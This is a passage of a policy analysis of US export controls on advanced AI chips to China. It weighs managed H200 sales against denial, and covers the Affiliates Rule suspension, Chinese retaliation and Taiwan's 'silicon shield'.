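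The argument also depends on China being unable to replace TSMC soon. McGuire (2025) told the same committee that chipmaking equipment gives the United States its most decisive leverage, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied machines. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gives Huawei as an example. Huawei launched an AI processor made on TSMC's 7 nm process in 2019, and Nvidia did not sell a 7 nm one until 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could not meet demand. The case shows how much a strong Chinese designer depended on TSMC, though moving to 7 nm first did not make Huawei's chip better than Nvidia's.

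If China cannot make enough chips, each one it imports adds to its total. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that even a short delay might matter because he expects AI systems to start speeding up their own improvement. He thinks the first country to reach that point may keep its lead permanently. Nobody can test this prediction in advance, and it makes almost any sale look too risky.

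Pottinger said H200s would help Chinese military programmes, including nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, drones and biological warfare. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese armed forces had bought Supermicro servers, although both were on the Entity List. This is good evidence that military researchers want American hardware, but it also shows that they can get some without a licence. They probably need far fewer chips than a company that trains frontier models, and smugglers may have brought hundreds of thousands into China. Denying chips is therefore more likely to affect the armed forces indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models they might adopt.

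Pottinger and Allen both compare selling chips to China with selling it nuclear submarines. Allen uses the comparison to argue that sales would not make Beijing give up its own chip industry, and it supports that point well. It is less useful for judging how dangerous the sales are, because a nuclear submarine has no civilian use and most of the approved H200 buyers are internet companies.

### The case for managed sales

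Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) explains how this might work. Nvidia's software platform supports the programming frameworks that most AI developers use, while Huawei's was built around its own framework. Switching platforms takes time and money, so a developer who has moved to Huawei may not want to move back.

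Sacks made a related argument about Huawei's income in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), saying that H20 sales would help stop Huawei from gaining a larger share of the world market. When the H200 rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Decoder reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had warned in 2025 that export bans could end up helping China's AI industry.

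Some of the disagreement is about how large a lead the United States needs over China. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the conditions on sales should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Pottinger and Feith want the gap to be as wide as possible. So two officials could agree on how many H200s China would buy and how it would use them, and still disagree about whether to sell.

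Supporters of managed sales also argue that the revenue funds American research. This argument was reasonable when Nvidia was smaller, but it is weak now. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of it from licensed sales to China. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share purchases, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is almost twelve times its licensed sales to China, which suggests it is not short of money for research. Even the $50 billion a year that Huang once hoped to earn in China would add only about 11% to Nvidia's revenue at the current rate.

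### What sales and bans do to Chinese chipmaking

China's government did not spend less on its chip industry when American chips were available, as it should have if sales made China less determined to build its own. In May 2024, when Chinese companies could buy H20s without a licence, Beijing set up its largest state chip fund so far, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In December 2025, days after Trump offered the H200, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering up to $70 billion more. Pottinger describes that money as already set aside, which goes further than Bloomberg's report.

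Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in January 2026 that China imported technology to catch up and perhaps take the lead. Sacks himself had doubts by then, saying in Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) that China was turning down the chips in favour of its own.

The claim that denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking has more support, at least as a claim about motivation. Allen reports that Chinese leaders treated the American ban on exports to the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full time to replacing American technology. Investors also seemed to think that Nvidia's troubles were good for its rivals. Gordon reports that shares in the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon rose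 15.7% in a day in August 2025, after Nvidia warned that it might be shut out of China's data-centre market.

But a country that wants an industry may not be able to build one. As Feith points out, China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable American controls, so it evidently does not need a ban to motivate it. Allen cites a 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which found that China was likely to beat its national targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. He concludes that the difficulty of each technology predicts China's progress better than the strength of the controls does. For AI processors, the controls have also withheld the machines and memory that Chinese companies need, and this has so far outweighed the extra motivation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in testimony quoted by the Coalition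 for a Prosperous America that export controls "have bought us some time".

Sacks's argument about Huawei's market share has a timing problem. In 2026 Huawei had enough customers but too little memory, so it could probably have sold every AI chip it made even if Nvidia had delivered many more H200s. Competition from Nvidia would hurt Huawei more once it can produce in volume, by forcing it to cut prices, but by then Beijing would have even less reason to allow that competition.

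The argument about software is stronger, but it doesn't depend on licences. Roughly 70% of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 came from foreign chips, nearly all American-designed, that they had bought, smuggled or rented. Most Chinese developers were therefore still using American technology after three years of denial. The November 2026 rule on rented computing could push them towards Huawei more than the refusal of H200 licences did.

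The programme was too small to show what would happen if China bought millions of H200s a year, and Beijing did as much as Washington to limit it.

### The cost of changing the rules

Some critics worry more about how often Washington changes its policy than about which policy it chooses. Businesses can plan around either a ban or permission if it lasts. The H20 went from unrestricted to blocked to licensed within about four months, and the companies that had ordered wafers and memory bore the cost. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say that controls have grown since 2022 "in fits and starts".

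YMTC's case supports these critics more than it supports opponents of the controls in general. According to Allen, the company began replacing its suppliers when no significant American export control applied to it, because it feared future controls. The same fear undermines managed sales, since a Chinese company is unlikely to let itself depend on the H200 when BIS can stop shipments by disqualifying a testing laboratory.

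Unclear rules also make enforcement harder. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar warned that chipmakers could cite doubts about the foundry due diligence rule as an excuse if BIS later took action against them (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

Defenders of frequent changes reply that the rules have to change as companies find ways around them. This is convincing for many of the changes. BIS could not have left the 2022 thresholds alone once Nvidia was selling the H800, or ignored front companies after Sophgo. Advance notice also gives buyers time to stockpile, as China did with high-bandwidth memory. But evasion does not explain why the administration allowed the H20 again in July 2025, when Lutnick linked the decision to rare earth magnets. To defend changes like that, supporters have to argue that flexibility gives the United States something to bargain with.

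### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest example of a control that became a negotiating tool. From 29 September 2025, it automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Under the Federal Register notice, ownership can be direct or indirect, and BIS adds together the stakes of several listed owners.

If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a chip designer, the designer is restricted because together they hold 55%. If one listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a designer, the holding company is restricted because of its owner, and the designer is restricted because of the holding company, even though the listed company's indirect stake in the designer is only 30%. Blank Rome, a law firm, says BIS wanted to bring its approach closer to the Treasury's sanctions rules.

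Under the rule, a foundry had to trace a customer's shareholders through every layer of ownership. The rule would probably not have stopped Sophgo, since there is no public evidence that Huawei owned half of that company. It was better suited to stopping a listed group that buys openly through its own subsidiaries.

The rule was in force for six weeks. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths, and the next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its new controls, each for a year. The National Law Review reports that China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which in effect lifted some controls dating from 2023.

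The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its suspension of the Affiliates Rule so that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted again. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) therefore advised companies to spend the year finding out who owned their customers. On 9 November 2026, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. It put off considering the public comments on the original rule until a later rulemaking. China also extended its pause on the October rare earth controls until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

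The trade looks good for Washington, which gave up a rule that was a few weeks old, kept the power to restore it, and regained access to minerals that American industry needs. However, China had imposed the October controls only after the rule appeared, so much of what Washington gained was the removal of a problem that the rule had helped to cause, and the real improvement was the general licences.

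Feith, who is more critical, says the administration shelved the rule because Beijing threatened retaliation, and that this reopened a basic route for evasion. By January the route will have been open for 14 months. He also told senators in June that additions to the Entity List were on course to be the fewest in a decade. The truce may have held officials back, since a government that trades away one control has an obvious reason to be cautious about others, but the low number does not prove it. The rule is also harder to use as a threat now, because restoring it would put the rare earth supply at risk again.

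### Chinese retaliation

China has retaliated more quickly and more forcefully as the dispute has gone on:

| US measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| Controls on chips and equipment, October 2022 | Ban on Micron's products in critical infrastructure, May 2023; licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 |
| Controls on HBM and 140 Entity List additions, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, 3 December 2024 |
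| New tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, 9 October 2025 |
| Rule on rented computing, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 |

The link in the top row is weak because the Chinese measures came months later and also followed Japanese and Dutch controls. The later responses took between one and ten days.

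China's October 2025 rare earth controls could have affected TSMC directly. China said it would review applications case by case if the rare earths were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, close to the threshold BIS uses for foundries. Taiwan's economy ministry said it did not expect much effect on chipmaking, because Taiwan got most of its rare earths from Europe, the United States and Japan. TSMC's equipment suppliers were more exposed, since their machines contain rare earth magnets.

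China's response to the November 2026 rule was angry but limited. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called it economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). A week later, China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). It kept its separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

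Beijing may have held back because of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days. Beijing may also have cared less about rented Nvidia chips than about its own companies' subsidiaries, which the Affiliates Rule had threatened. Either way, Washington tightened a major chip control without ending the truce, at least for the first few weeks. The short extensions let China reconsider in January.

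### Taiwan's security

Many people in Taiwan believe that TSMC helps protect the island. Under this "silicon shield" theory, an attack would cut off China's own chip supply and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Denying China access to TSMC could weaken this protection. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast about the H20, raises the argument that China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it depends on chips made by TSMC. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has made a similar case for letting China buy chips from TSMC while withholding chipmaking equipment from it.

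The worry is mainly about relative losses. If TSMC supplied both the United States and China, a war that destroyed its factories would hurt both. If it supplied only the United States and its allies, they would lose nearly all their AI processors in such a war, while China would lose much less. A Chinese leader who thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead in AI might even see the factories as a target.

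This was a weak objection to the early controls, which covered only a small part of what China buys from Taiwan. China imported over $100 billion of Taiwanese chips in 2021, the year after Huawei lost access to TSMC. The objection has become stronger since November 2026, because the foundry rule now also affects Chinese designs for phones, televisions and cars. But China still gets older chips from TSMC, and its factories assemble many foreign products that contain newer ones.

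A more basic problem is that Beijing's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. Pottinger questioned the silicon shield in 2022, arguing that China's leaders do not weigh costs the way outsiders expect. The timing of Chinese military exercises fits his view. The large exercises of August 2022 followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and those of May 2024 followed the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te. Neither was a response to a chip control. Economic costs might, however, count for more in a decision to start a war than in a decision to hold exercises.

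Supporters of denial would add that Taiwan is the most likely target of any weapon that Chinese AI improves. Taiwan also depends on American arms and support, so refusing to cooperate with the controls would carry risks. Its government has moved towards the American position by blacklisting Huawei and planning its own limits on AI chips. It made some of those commitments while negotiating over tariffs, so they are only partial evidence of its views on security.

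China may have more reason to avoid a war if it still receives chips, or hopes to receive them again, because a war could end that access. A licence policy that sometimes approves harmless designs would preserve part of this incentive, while a permanent ban on everything at 16 nm and below would remove most of it.
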